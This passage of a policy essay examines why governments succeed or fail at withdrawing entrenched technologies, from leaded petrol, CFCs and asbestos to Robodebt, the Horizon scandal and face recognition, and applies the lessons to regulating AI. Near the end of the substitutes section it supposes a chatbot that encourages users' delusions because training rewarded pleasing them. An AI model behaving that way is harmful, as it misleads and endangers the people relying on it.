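| Saccharin, 1977 | No other artificial sweetener | Congress, which blocked it | Kept, with a warning |
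| TikTok in India, 2020 | YouTube, Instagram | The national government, which had ordered it | Withdrawn |
| TikTok in the US, 2025 | YouTube, Instagram | The president, who refused to enforce it | Kept, with new owners |
| Paris scooters, 2023 | Metro, bicycles, private scooters | The mayor, who wanted it | Withdrawn |

These cases can't show how often users win. They are well known because they involved a public fight or a surprising result. Hardly anyone writes about an additive that disappeared without complaint, or an app that a minister considered banning but didn't. Governments succeed more often than the table suggests if there were many quiet withdrawals, and less often if there were many abandoned plans. With only five cases, several explanations will fit equally well.

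Whether users had a ready substitute matches the outcome in four of the five cases. The exception is TikTok in the United States, which survived although its users had other places to watch videos. How strongly users are attached probably matters too, but this is difficult to measure before a ban. Pew could count how many TikTok users opposed a ban, but not how many would have changed their vote over it. The Paris vote is better evidence because people had to give up part of their Sunday to take part. Its result suggests that most riders were only mildly attached to the scooters.

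Formal organisation seems to matter less than expected. Saccharin's users won by angering members of Congress, as did the people whom Reagan cut off from disability insurance. TikTok's creators were organised enough to take their case to the Supreme Court, but lost 9–0.

In both cases where users kept the product, someone who could stop the ban stood to gain from stopping it. Congress could make the FDA look foolish, and Trump could present himself as TikTok's rescuer. The Indian government and the mayor of Paris both wanted their bans, and users had no sympathetic ally who could overrule them. These two bans were also easier to sustain because Indians could blame China for the loss of TikTok and Parisians could blame one another, whereas American dieters could blame a federal agency.

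Whether a ban lasts depends little on regime type. The United States, India and France all have elected governments, and China's rules on AI companions also took a popular product away from its users. The number of bodies that can undo a decision seems to matter more. In India, a ministry could block an app by itself. In the United States, the courts kept TikTok available in 2020 and the president did so in 2025. An American regulator that wanted to ban a popular chatbot would therefore need several other institutions to let the ban stand.

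## Do substitutes and compensation decide? Petrol, CFCs, asbestos and guns

Scooters and video apps are easy to remove because little else depends on them. By contrast, refineries and engines were designed around leaded petrol, 1980s refrigerators ran on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and builders and carmakers used asbestos wherever something might catch fire. Rich countries nevertheless got rid of nearly all their leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos, and in 1996 Australia made its citizens hand in about 640,000 guns.

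One explanation is that an entrenched technology disappears when a substitute exists or when someone pays its users and makers for their losses. If so, the uses with good substitutes should disappear first, and those without them should last longest.

### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to raise its octane, the property that stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that when refiners eventually removed the lead, other additives supplied about a third of the lost octane and changes to the refining process supplied most of the rest. Every alternative cost more than lead, so no refiner had a reason to switch first.

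The first push against leaded petrol came from limits on other exhaust pollutants. To meet them, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and lead ruins these converters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued rules in 1973 that made filling stations offer unleaded petrol, and the new cars had fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit.

Demand therefore shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol as new cars replaced old ones, and nobody had to give up a car they already owned. By the early 1980s, this turnover and the EPA's limits on refiners had cut the amount of lead in petrol by about 80%. Some drivers cheated by using leaded petrol, which usually cost less. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) reports a 1983 survey which found that 15.5% of the vehicles that should have used unleaded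 were running on leaded.

In 1981 the Reagan administration reviewed the limits on lead in petrol, and all sides expected it to loosen them, but the EPA tightened them in October 1982. Many refiners had fought lead rules since the 1920s, but Loeb points out in *Leading the Charge* that they now opposed the White House's attempt to relax them. Newell and Rogers' explanation is that several large refiners had already invested in making petrol with less lead, so strict limits would hurt their smaller rivals more.

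Government policy had helped create the small refiners, which had the most to lose from lead limits. Federal oil controls had favoured them, and the number of American refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. Ending the controls brought the number back down within two years.

The EPA also made the limits cheaper to meet by letting refineries trade. From late 1982, leaded petrol could contain an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, but two refineries could meet that average jointly. Suppose a large refinery makes 100 million gallons at 0.9 grams and a small one makes 20 million gallons at 2.1 grams. Together they use 132 million grams in 120 million gallons, an average of 1.1. If removing a gram costs the large refinery 1 cent and the small one 4 cents, the large refinery can remove the extra 20 million grams for $200,000, while the small one would have to spend $800,000. Both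 gain if the small refinery pays the large one any amount between those two figures.

In 1985 the EPA added banking, which let refiners who cut lead early save the unused allowance for the next two years. Newell and Rogers estimated that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though the system probably also led to more violations and gave the EPA more to police. *Policy Induced Technology Adoption* (Newell and Kerr, 2003) found evidence that the system led refineries to adopt new equipment more efficiently.

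The limit on lead in petrol fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Schwartz and colleagues wrote the cost-benefit study behind these cuts. Almost all the cost was in refining. The benefits included less need for medical care and special schooling among children, fewer heart attacks and strokes among men, and lower repair bills, since lead corrodes exhausts and fouls spark plugs. The research linking lead to blood pressure was so new that the EPA did not rely on it, but Newell and Rogers report that the benefits clearly exceeded the costs even without it. EPA (2018) reviewed fifteen of the agency's cost-benefit studies and credited the stricter lead standard with the largest net benefits, $6.7 billion.

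The EPA limited lead to 0.1 grams per gallon instead of banning it because some older engines, including those in farm machinery, seemed to need a little lead to protect their valves. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), the agency had concluded from three studies that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon. Drivers got no compensation. *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal to reduce leaded gasoline use*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, found that poorer households with cars would face comparatively high costs because more of their cars needed leaded fuel.

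In 1986 Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data. The United States banned it for road vehicles from 1996, when few of the old cars were left. UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002. The last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, nearly half a century after unleaded petrol went on sale in the United States. A substitute can therefore exist for decades before everyone uses it.

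### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Pumps and other gases were good enough substitutes in spray cans, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning, and world production was growing again by the mid-1980s.

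The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. Poorer countries with low consumption got ten more years. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Each new member left outsiders with fewer places to buy CFCs or sell goods made with them, which made joining more attractive, much as in Arthur's model.

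China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol until richer countries offered to pay. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching in poorer countries. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, and both soon did. The members later brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010.

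DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed its position as substitutes became a realistic prospect. It had researched alternatives in the 1970s but wound the work down around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In September 1986, a year before the treaty, it endorsed international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. In early March 1988 its chairman still told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

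Scholars disagree about whether substitutes for CFCs led to the agreement or resulted from it. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation suited DuPont's business. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and a company with a head start on costlier replacements would gain if governments banned CFCs everywhere. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set their targets before industry could meet them, and that firms then looked for alternatives because they knew CFC sales would shrink. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also gives the agreement much of the credit, because the treaty's expert panels kept finding that users could cut back faster than anyone had thought.

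The timing mostly supports Benedick and Parson. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned, which is hard to explain if substitutes alone were driving events. But the earlier research had already identified promising compounds, so DuPont had some idea of what it would sell instead and could support a limit in 1986. A company without such compounds would probably have kept opposing one. This case is encouraging for governments because the substitute did not have to be on sale before they acted.

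The substitutes had faults too. HCFCs also damage ozone, though much less, and the treaty later phased them out as well. HFCs don't damage ozone but do warm the climate, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut them.

### Asbestos in court

American use of raw asbestos peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973. Evidence that it gave workers cancer had begun to emerge in the 1930s, and scientists broadly agreed on the danger by the 1960s, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023). The EPA started work on a rule in 1979 and issued it ten years later. The rule banned most asbestos products in three stages, with the timing based partly on how soon substitutes would be available. The agency expected it to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the counting method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

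The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had to use the "least burdensome" rule that would deal with the risk. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, wrote that the agency had compared a complete ban only with no further action. It had not worked out how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save, so it couldn't show that a ban was necessary.

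Much of the ruling is about substitutes. The EPA had banned some products that had no substitutes because it expected the ban to make companies develop them. The court accepted that this can happen, as it had just begun to with CFCs, but required stronger evidence for such a ban. It also faulted the agency for refusing to assess the substitutes that did exist. Smith wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, and making PVC involves a known carcinogen.

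Car brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA expected to prevent. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the court said a ban for new cars appeared reasonable. But older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and there was credible evidence that replacement parts made of other materials might cause more crashes. Old farm engines that needed lead had posed the same difficulty, and the EPA had left some lead in petrol for them. For brakes, it relied on another agency to regulate the replacements later.

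The cost looked absurd for some products, such as asbestos pipe, where the EPA itself estimated that the ban would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million each. But the agency had counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, although asbestos cancers can take decades to appear, and treated any saved later as benefits it couldn't measure. Smith pointed out that a worker starting at twenty would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count ended.

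Rothschild's research in the EPA's archives suggests that the agency could have won in court, because it already had information that would have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds. She blames the loss on the agency's refusal to put full numbers on the benefits and its long dispute with the White House budget office over which agency should handle asbestos. The petrol case supports her, because there the EPA counted even the benefits to spark plugs. After the 1991 court decision, the EPA never reissued the asbestos ban, and for decades it did not use the same power to ban any other chemical already on the market.

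Asbestos use kept falling anyway. Flanagan (2026), in *Asbestos*, attributes this to health and liability concerns, which led companies to replace it with other materials. By 2018, American consumption was down to 500 tons or less a year, all of it in plants that use asbestos screens, called diaphragms, to make chlorine and caustic soda. These figures exclude asbestos in imported products. Substitutes and lawsuits evidently achieved most of the reduction that the court had stopped the EPA from requiring, though people were still exposed in the meantime.

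Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA may no longer consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. In 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) estimates that converting the last eight chlorine plants that use it will take $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. The plants would eventually have spent most of that without the rule, and new equipment uses less energy, so the estimated net effect on the industry ranges from a saving of $1 million a year to a cost of $43 million a year. The agency could quantify cancer benefits of only about $6,000 a year at most. It expected other benefits, including millions of dollars' worth of cleaner air, but a rule with those figures would have had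 little chance under the 1991 test.

The chlorine plants had more leverage over the government than their number suggests, because cities use chlorine to purify water. Insurance Journal's *EPA Bans Asbestos, Still in Use Decades After Partial Ban* (2024) reports a warning from an association of public wastewater agencies that an immediate ban would "almost certainly cause shortages". The association then supported the final rule, which banned asbestos imports at once but gave the plants time to convert. Under the deadlines in EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1*, six of the eight plants must convert within five years. A company converting several plants to the more complicated technology gets eight years for the second and twelve for the third. One nuclear waste site may use asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037.

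The ban has survived so far. In 2025 the Trump administration said it would review the rule, then dropped the plan three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. The court held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) that none of the challengers had shown in time that the rule injured them, so it never considered whether the ban was lawful. The chemical associations had addressed their injury in about one sentence. Olin, a chlorine maker that the rule directly regulates, had withdrawn from the case in May, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026).

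An asbestos ban might have been overturned for a second time if a company had properly proved its injury. In September the same court had struck down an EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride at industry's request (Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride Rule*).

### Australia's gun buyback

On 28 April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a tourist site in Tasmania. John Howard had been Australia's prime minister for less than two months. Within two weeks he got every state and territory to agree to ban semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns for most owners. He needed them all to agree because the states regulate gun ownership, while the national government controls imports.

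Owners had about a year to hand in the banned weapons, and the government paid them roughly what the guns were worth. They surrendered about 640,000, which common estimates put at around a fifth of the country's guns. Compensation came to a little over A$300 million, or somewhat less than A$500 a weapon. To pay for it, Howard raised the income levy that helps fund public health care from 1.5% to 1.7% for one year. Someone with a taxable income of A$40,000 paid an extra A$80.

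Australia's national government paid owners partly out of generosity and partly because the constitution requires fair terms when it acquires property. Owners could spend the money on a gun that remained legal, such as a bolt-action rifle, which is slower but does most of what a farmer or hunter needs. Some farmers with a particular need could keep certain semi-automatics.

Compensation did not prevent a backlash. Howard wore a bulletproof vest to address one hostile crowd of gun owners. His coalition partner, the National Party, lost rural voters to One Nation, a new party that opposed the gun laws, immigration and much else. In the Queensland election of June 1998, One Nation won nearly 23% of the vote and the conservative state government fell. It is hard to say how much of this was about guns. Howard won re-election that October with a smaller majority and governed until 2007. The Labor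 opposition had backed the ban, so angry owners could punish him only by voting for a minor party.

In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them legally owned six guns. Australia by then had more than four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, because people had kept buying the permitted kinds. Anthony Albanese's government announced another national buyback, and in January 2026 parliament passed a law to support it. New South Wales limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and some sport shooters to ten.

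These measures show that even a popular, well-funded reversal can need repeating a generation later. They restrict how many guns a person may own, whereas the 1996 ban mainly restricted which kinds. An owner who gives up his fifth rifle still has four, so he has a better substitute than owners did in 1996. Even so, the politics were harder. Howard's old coalition, now in opposition, voted against the national law, and some states and territories resisted paying half the cost.

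### What the four cases have in common

The dates in this table depend on when one thinks the harm was known. For petrol, the table uses the late 1970s, when studies of lead and children's IQ were accumulating, although people had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous.

| Case | Known harm to removal | Substitute | Compensation | Veto points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | About 17 years (1979 to 1996) | Unleaded petrol, at a higher refining cost | None for drivers; tradable credits for refiners | White House review, courts | Gone from road fuel; worldwide by 2021 |
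| CFCs | 22 years in rich countries, 36 in poorer ones | In development when the treaty was signed | A fund for poorer countries | Each country had to agree | Production almost ended |
| Asbestos, US | Over 60 years, with some uses continuing | Good for most uses, costly for chlorine plants | None; long deadlines | Budget office, courts | Raw use down by over 99.9%; ban in force |
| Semi-automatic guns, Australia | About 10 years (1987 shootings in Melbourne to 1997) | Manually operated guns | Market value | Eight states and territories | Most owners lost them; total gun numbers recovered |

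The availability of substitutes explains these outcomes better than compensation does. American drivers and asbestos users got no money, yet leaded petrol and asbestos were still phased out. Because the technology mostly disappeared in all four cases, comparing the cases can't show what happens without a substitute. Comparing uses within each case is more helpful. The last uses to remain included leaded petrol in old engines, asbestos in chlorine plants, guns for farmers with a special need, and CFCs in asthma inhalers, which the treaty exempted for years. In each case, the exceptions went to users with poor alternatives, as we would expect if substitutes matter.

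But the availability of a substitute doesn't determine when a government can act. Asbestos-free brakes were standard on new cars in 1991, and the ban still failed. Saccharin's users blocked a ban because they had no alternative, whereas the asbestos companies won partly because the EPA had not done the necessary calculations. Compensation seems to matter most when somebody has the power to refuse. China and India could stay out of a treaty, and the Australian constitution protected gun owners' property. American drivers had no comparable power, and they paid for their own new cars.

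AI services share some of the features that helped. Customers can often switch suppliers quickly, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude, whereas the switch to unleaded petrol had to wait for old cars to wear out. A supplier with a safer model ready may also back a ban on the older kind, as the large refiners backed strict limits on lead. A government could also follow the example of the catalytic converter by requiring new hospital equipment to work only with models that had passed a safety test. More hospitals would then need a tested model as they bought new equipment, and nobody would have to scrap a working machine.

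The biggest difference is that unleaded petrol contains no lead, while a rival chatbot may have the same fault as the one a government withdraws, because suppliers train their models in similar ways on similar data. If a chatbot encourages delusions because its training rewarded it for pleasing users, moving its users to another chatbot trained the same way would achieve little. The nearest comparison is the move from asbestos pipe to PVC, and the Fifth Circuit's complaint would apply. Somebody has to test the substitute for the original harm before calling the switch a success. For some harms, the only substitute without the fault may be a person, who costs more and may be out of practice.

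AI also lacks a convenient unit of harm. Refiners could trade lead credits because anyone with the right equipment could measure grams per gallon, and a gram from one refinery did about as much damage as a gram from another. A regulator could count wrongly refused benefit claims in a similar way, but manipulation and lost skill would be much harder to count, so it could not easily let suppliers trade reductions in them. Buybacks would also be difficult, because the Australian police could crush the rifles they bought, but a firm paid to give up an open-weight model could keep a copy.

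## Can those harmed outweigh those served? Automated decisions and face recognition

Dieters and TikTok users defended products they enjoyed. When a government agency automates its decisions, the agency usually depends on the system most, and the people subject to those decisions may be better off without the system. Those people can be numerous but still have little political power, because many are poor, few know one another, and some never learn that a computer was involved.

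Three governments have nevertheless dropped such systems under pressure. England abandoned an exam-grading algorithm after four days, but Australia took more than four years to end an unlawful debt scheme that harmed more people.

### England's exam results

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got at A level, the qualification that decides most university places, and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected these estimates to be generous, so it used an algorithm to adjust them, largely to match each school's past results. A strong student at a school that rarely got top grades could therefore lose one however good her work was.

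Students received the adjusted grades on Thursday 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates and 2.2% were higher. Its figures imply that about 184,000 students, two-thirds of the total, had at least one grade lowered. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results a "robust set of grades", according to a report reproduced by AACRAO, an American association of college registrars. The following Monday, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the adjusted grade.

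The students could organise quickly because they all got their grades on the same morning. They already knew one another, had parents and teachers to speak up for them, and could compare their grades with those their schools had predicted. University places would be gone within days, so they couldn't wait for a review. Scotland had abandoned its adjustments two days before the English results came out, which made it hard for ministers in London to argue that they had no choice.

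The adjustments also looked unfair. Ofqual let very small classes keep the grades their teachers had given because it had too few past results to adjust them reliably, and private schools had more small classes. The algorithm lowered 33.8% of grades at private schools, compared with 45.6% at further education colleges. Ofqual later found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students, but that finding is unlikely to have reassured students who had just lost university places.

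Reverting to teachers' grades was easy because the exam boards already held them. But the share of grades at A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and universities had to find room for many more students who had met their offers. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says that the calculated grades "did not command public confidence". The government later shifted the blame onto what Johnson called a "mutant algorithm" and onto the head of Ofqual, who resigned.

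### A Dutch court stops SyRI

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights, authorities used it in poor and marginalised neighbourhoods. They did not tell people that the system had flagged them, so people could not compare results with their neighbours, and no crowd gathered to protest outside a ministry.

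Five organisations and two individuals sued instead. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). Article 8 lets a government intrude on privacy for a good reason, and the judges accepted that catching fraud was one. But when they weighed that reason against the intrusion, they found the government's interests too weak to justify it, according to ESCR-Net (2020), a network of human rights groups.

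The government's secrecy counted heavily against it. It had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, so the court could not check whether the system was discriminating against poor people or immigrants. The seven claimants therefore didn't have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been very difficult because the people concerned did not know they had been accused. They won with a good legal argument, and the anger of hundreds of thousands of people might not have achieved the same result.

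The government did not appeal. SyRI was also easy to give up, because local authorities had used it in only a handful of projects and could keep investigating fraud in other ways. But officials still wanted to combine data. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a bill that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The law lets several partnerships of public bodies share personal data to look for crime and fraud.

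### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. The tax office knew each person's annual earnings, but each fortnight's benefit depended on earnings in that fortnight. The scheme divided annual earnings evenly across the year, a method called income averaging.

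Suppose a student works full time for half the year and earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She earns nothing in the other 13 and claims benefit only then. Her annual income is A$13,000, and averaging spreads it over all 26 fortnights:

$$\frac{\$13{,}000}{26} = \$500$$

On paper, she now has A$500 of income in every fortnight when she was out of work. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

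The scheme then required her to prove that the figure was wrong, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left five years earlier. If she couldn't, or never saw the letter, the government could deduct the money from her benefits or her tax refund. In a 2015 trial, about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them.

The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Those who paid were charged an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Most had little money, and some killed themselves.

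### Five years of warnings

Officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The same year, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of the averaged debts were different, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a summary of the public inquiry into the scheme.

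By January 2017 newspapers were full of complaints. Human Services paused parts of the scheme to improve it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints against the government, began an inquiry. The pause shows that the department could manage without averaging, at least in some cases and for a few months. But the department resumed the paused parts after the Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme complied with the law. Social Services had misled his office about its 2014 legal advice. The inquiry could have ended Robodebt, but ministers and officials cited his report whenever anyone criticised the scheme, which helped to prolong it.

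People who challenged their own debts often won, but this did little for anyone else. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging gave too little evidence of a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other people with the same problem never heard of them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide.

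A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, continued after the department dropped her debt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and a class action began the same month. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020.

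Stopping Robodebt in 2017 would not have interrupted anyone's benefit payments. The government depended on the scheme because it had already included the expected savings in its budget. The package that included Robodebt was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and ending the scheme would have meant replacing the lost savings and admitting that it might be illegal. Even with the online system, the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

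### How officials and ministers avoided responsibility

In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Its report (2023) found that officials had dealt with the legal objection to averaging by leaving averaging out of their proposal to the cabinet. They wrote instead that the way income was assessed would not change.

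Morrison had signed an earlier briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. The commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why that warning had disappeared. It also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister in 2017, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

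Several of the officials' decisions kept bad news from being written down. An acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice in January 2017, and the commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, stopped the work. Later that year, the consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report when, according to the commission, Campbell decided it should not be delivered. A minister who never receives such a document can truthfully say that nobody told him. Weaver lists the missing audit as a way to avoid blame, and these decisions applied it at several levels of the same organisation.

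The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The agency referred neither to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It found the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not acted corruptly.

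The public inquiry came too late to stop Robodebt, but it greatly increased what the victims received. In 2021 the government settled the class action for A$112 million, on top of refunding what it had collected. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The inquiry later published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had lacked, and two victims used them to challenge the settlement.

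Justice Beach approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. Under the terms set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government will pay another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

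### Horizon: redress without removal

Redress means making up for the harm a system has done, by paying the victims or clearing their names. Removal means ending the system's use. Robodebt ended before its victims received redress, and they are still waiting for some of it. In the British Post Office scandal, redress came first, and the system is still in use.

The government-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches, and the self-employed sub-postmasters who ran them had to make up the difference. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures. Many of them had called the helpline and been told that nobody else was having trouble, so for years each of them dealt with the Post Office alone.

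In 2019 a group of 555 sub-postmasters won in the High Court, where the judge found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls. The appeal courts then began to quash convictions, but slowly. In January 2024 millions watched an ITV drama about the case. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing in bulk the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland soon did the same.

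Horizon was still running in June 2026, according to Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract* (2026). The Post Office has extended Fujitsu's contract to 31 March 2027 and has said it may need another six to twelve months after that. The latest one-year extension costs £41 million before tax, according to the Post Office's response to a freedom of information request.

Replacement has been slow partly because the Post Office first tried to build its own system, which it expected to finish by March 2024 for £200 million. Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that delays pushed the estimate as high as £2 billion. In 2025 the Post Office gave up and turned to outside suppliers. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* describes two contracts worth £492 million in total, including £169.2 million for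 new software.

Even a change of supplier will not remove Horizon at once. A spokeswoman told The Independent that a different company would take over Horizon while a new system was developed. The London Economic cites BBC sources who said Fujitsu might stay until 2028 and new software was still a "long way off". Horizon handles transactions at more than 11,000 branches, and a post office can't pay out a pension or accept a bill payment without a working till. The Post Office has wanted to leave Horizon for years, with political support, but has never had another system to move to.

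Parliament could clear hundreds of people in a few months because that took only a vote and money. Clearing them also relieved much of the pressure on politicians, since voters had been angry about innocent people with criminal records and were much less interested in procurement. Redress can therefore make removing a system less urgent, even though redress is right in itself.

Keeping the software has probably done less harm than this suggests. The High Court found later versions of Horizon more reliable than the early ones, and the Post Office no longer prosecutes its own sub-postmasters. The worst harm came from treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft, which the Post Office could stop doing without changing any code. However, many sub-postmasters said in a 2024 survey for the public inquiry that they still saw discrepancies they couldn't explain.

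### Face recognition comes back

Police use face recognition to compare a photograph of a suspect, often taken from a security camera, with a database of known faces. A wrong match can lead police to arrest an innocent person. Randal Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. But by early 2025 journalists had found only about eight such arrests in the United States, most of them of black people. Many more people object to police being able to identify anyone in a crowd, but for most of them the danger is remote.

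From 2019 to 2021, about two dozen American states and cities restricted face recognition. Campaigners pointed to government tests from 2019 in which many algorithms produced far more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones. Three of the places that adopted bans later loosened them.

| | Original ban | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019: no city department could use face recognition | 2024: voters let police try new surveillance tools for a year before the city's legislators approve a policy |
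| New Orleans | 2020: police could not use face recognition | 2022: police could search for suspects in violent crimes, with reports to the council |
| Virginia | 2021: local and campus police needed specific permission from the legislature | 2022: police could use tested algorithms for listed purposes |

In New Orleans, the mayor and the police chief pressed for the change. Murders had risen steeply, and the chief said his officers needed the technology to solve them. The rise showed that the city had a serious problem, but not that face recognition would help. The reports the council had asked for later gave some evidence on whether it did. Politico examined 15 searches from roughly the first year and found that nine produced no match and three of the six matches were wrong. All but one of the searches were for black suspects.

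Virginia's police had also wanted the technology back, and Senator Scott Surovell sponsored the bill that allowed it. The law requires an algorithm to find the right person at least 98% of the time in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, with little variation between demographic groups. A match alone is not enough to justify an arrest. Virginia addressed the complaint about bias better than New Orleans did. But the 98% figure applies only when the right person is in the database. If he isn't, the algorithm may still return somebody who looks like him. Security footage is also often worse than the photographs used in tests.

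San Francisco's change came through Proposition E, a ballot measure that Mayor London Breed put forward and about 54% of voters approved. Its supporters talked mostly about car break-ins, police chases and the time officers spent on paperwork, and offered little evidence about face recognition. The measure did not repeal the 2019 ban, but opponents feared it would help police get around the ban. Officers had already done so by asking other police forces to run searches for them, at least five times since the ban according to a 2024 Washington Post report, though none produced a match.

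San Francisco's police had tested face recognition but were not using it regularly in 2019, so the city's ban mostly prevented a deployment. The other two bans took the tool away from police who had been using it, and both lasted less than two years.

By mid-2025, none of the three places had restored its original ban. Police in New Orleans had gone well beyond even the looser rules, receiving live alerts from a private camera network when it recognised a wanted person. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025 after questions about whether they were legal, and the council then considered a proposal to permit them.

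### What made victims effective

How quickly governments acted had little to do with how many people were harmed. Robodebt wrongly charged more than twice as many people as the exam algorithm marked down, yet it lasted years longer.

| System | How people were harmed | What the agency could use instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam algorithm | All on one morning | Teachers' grades, already collected | Dropped in four days |
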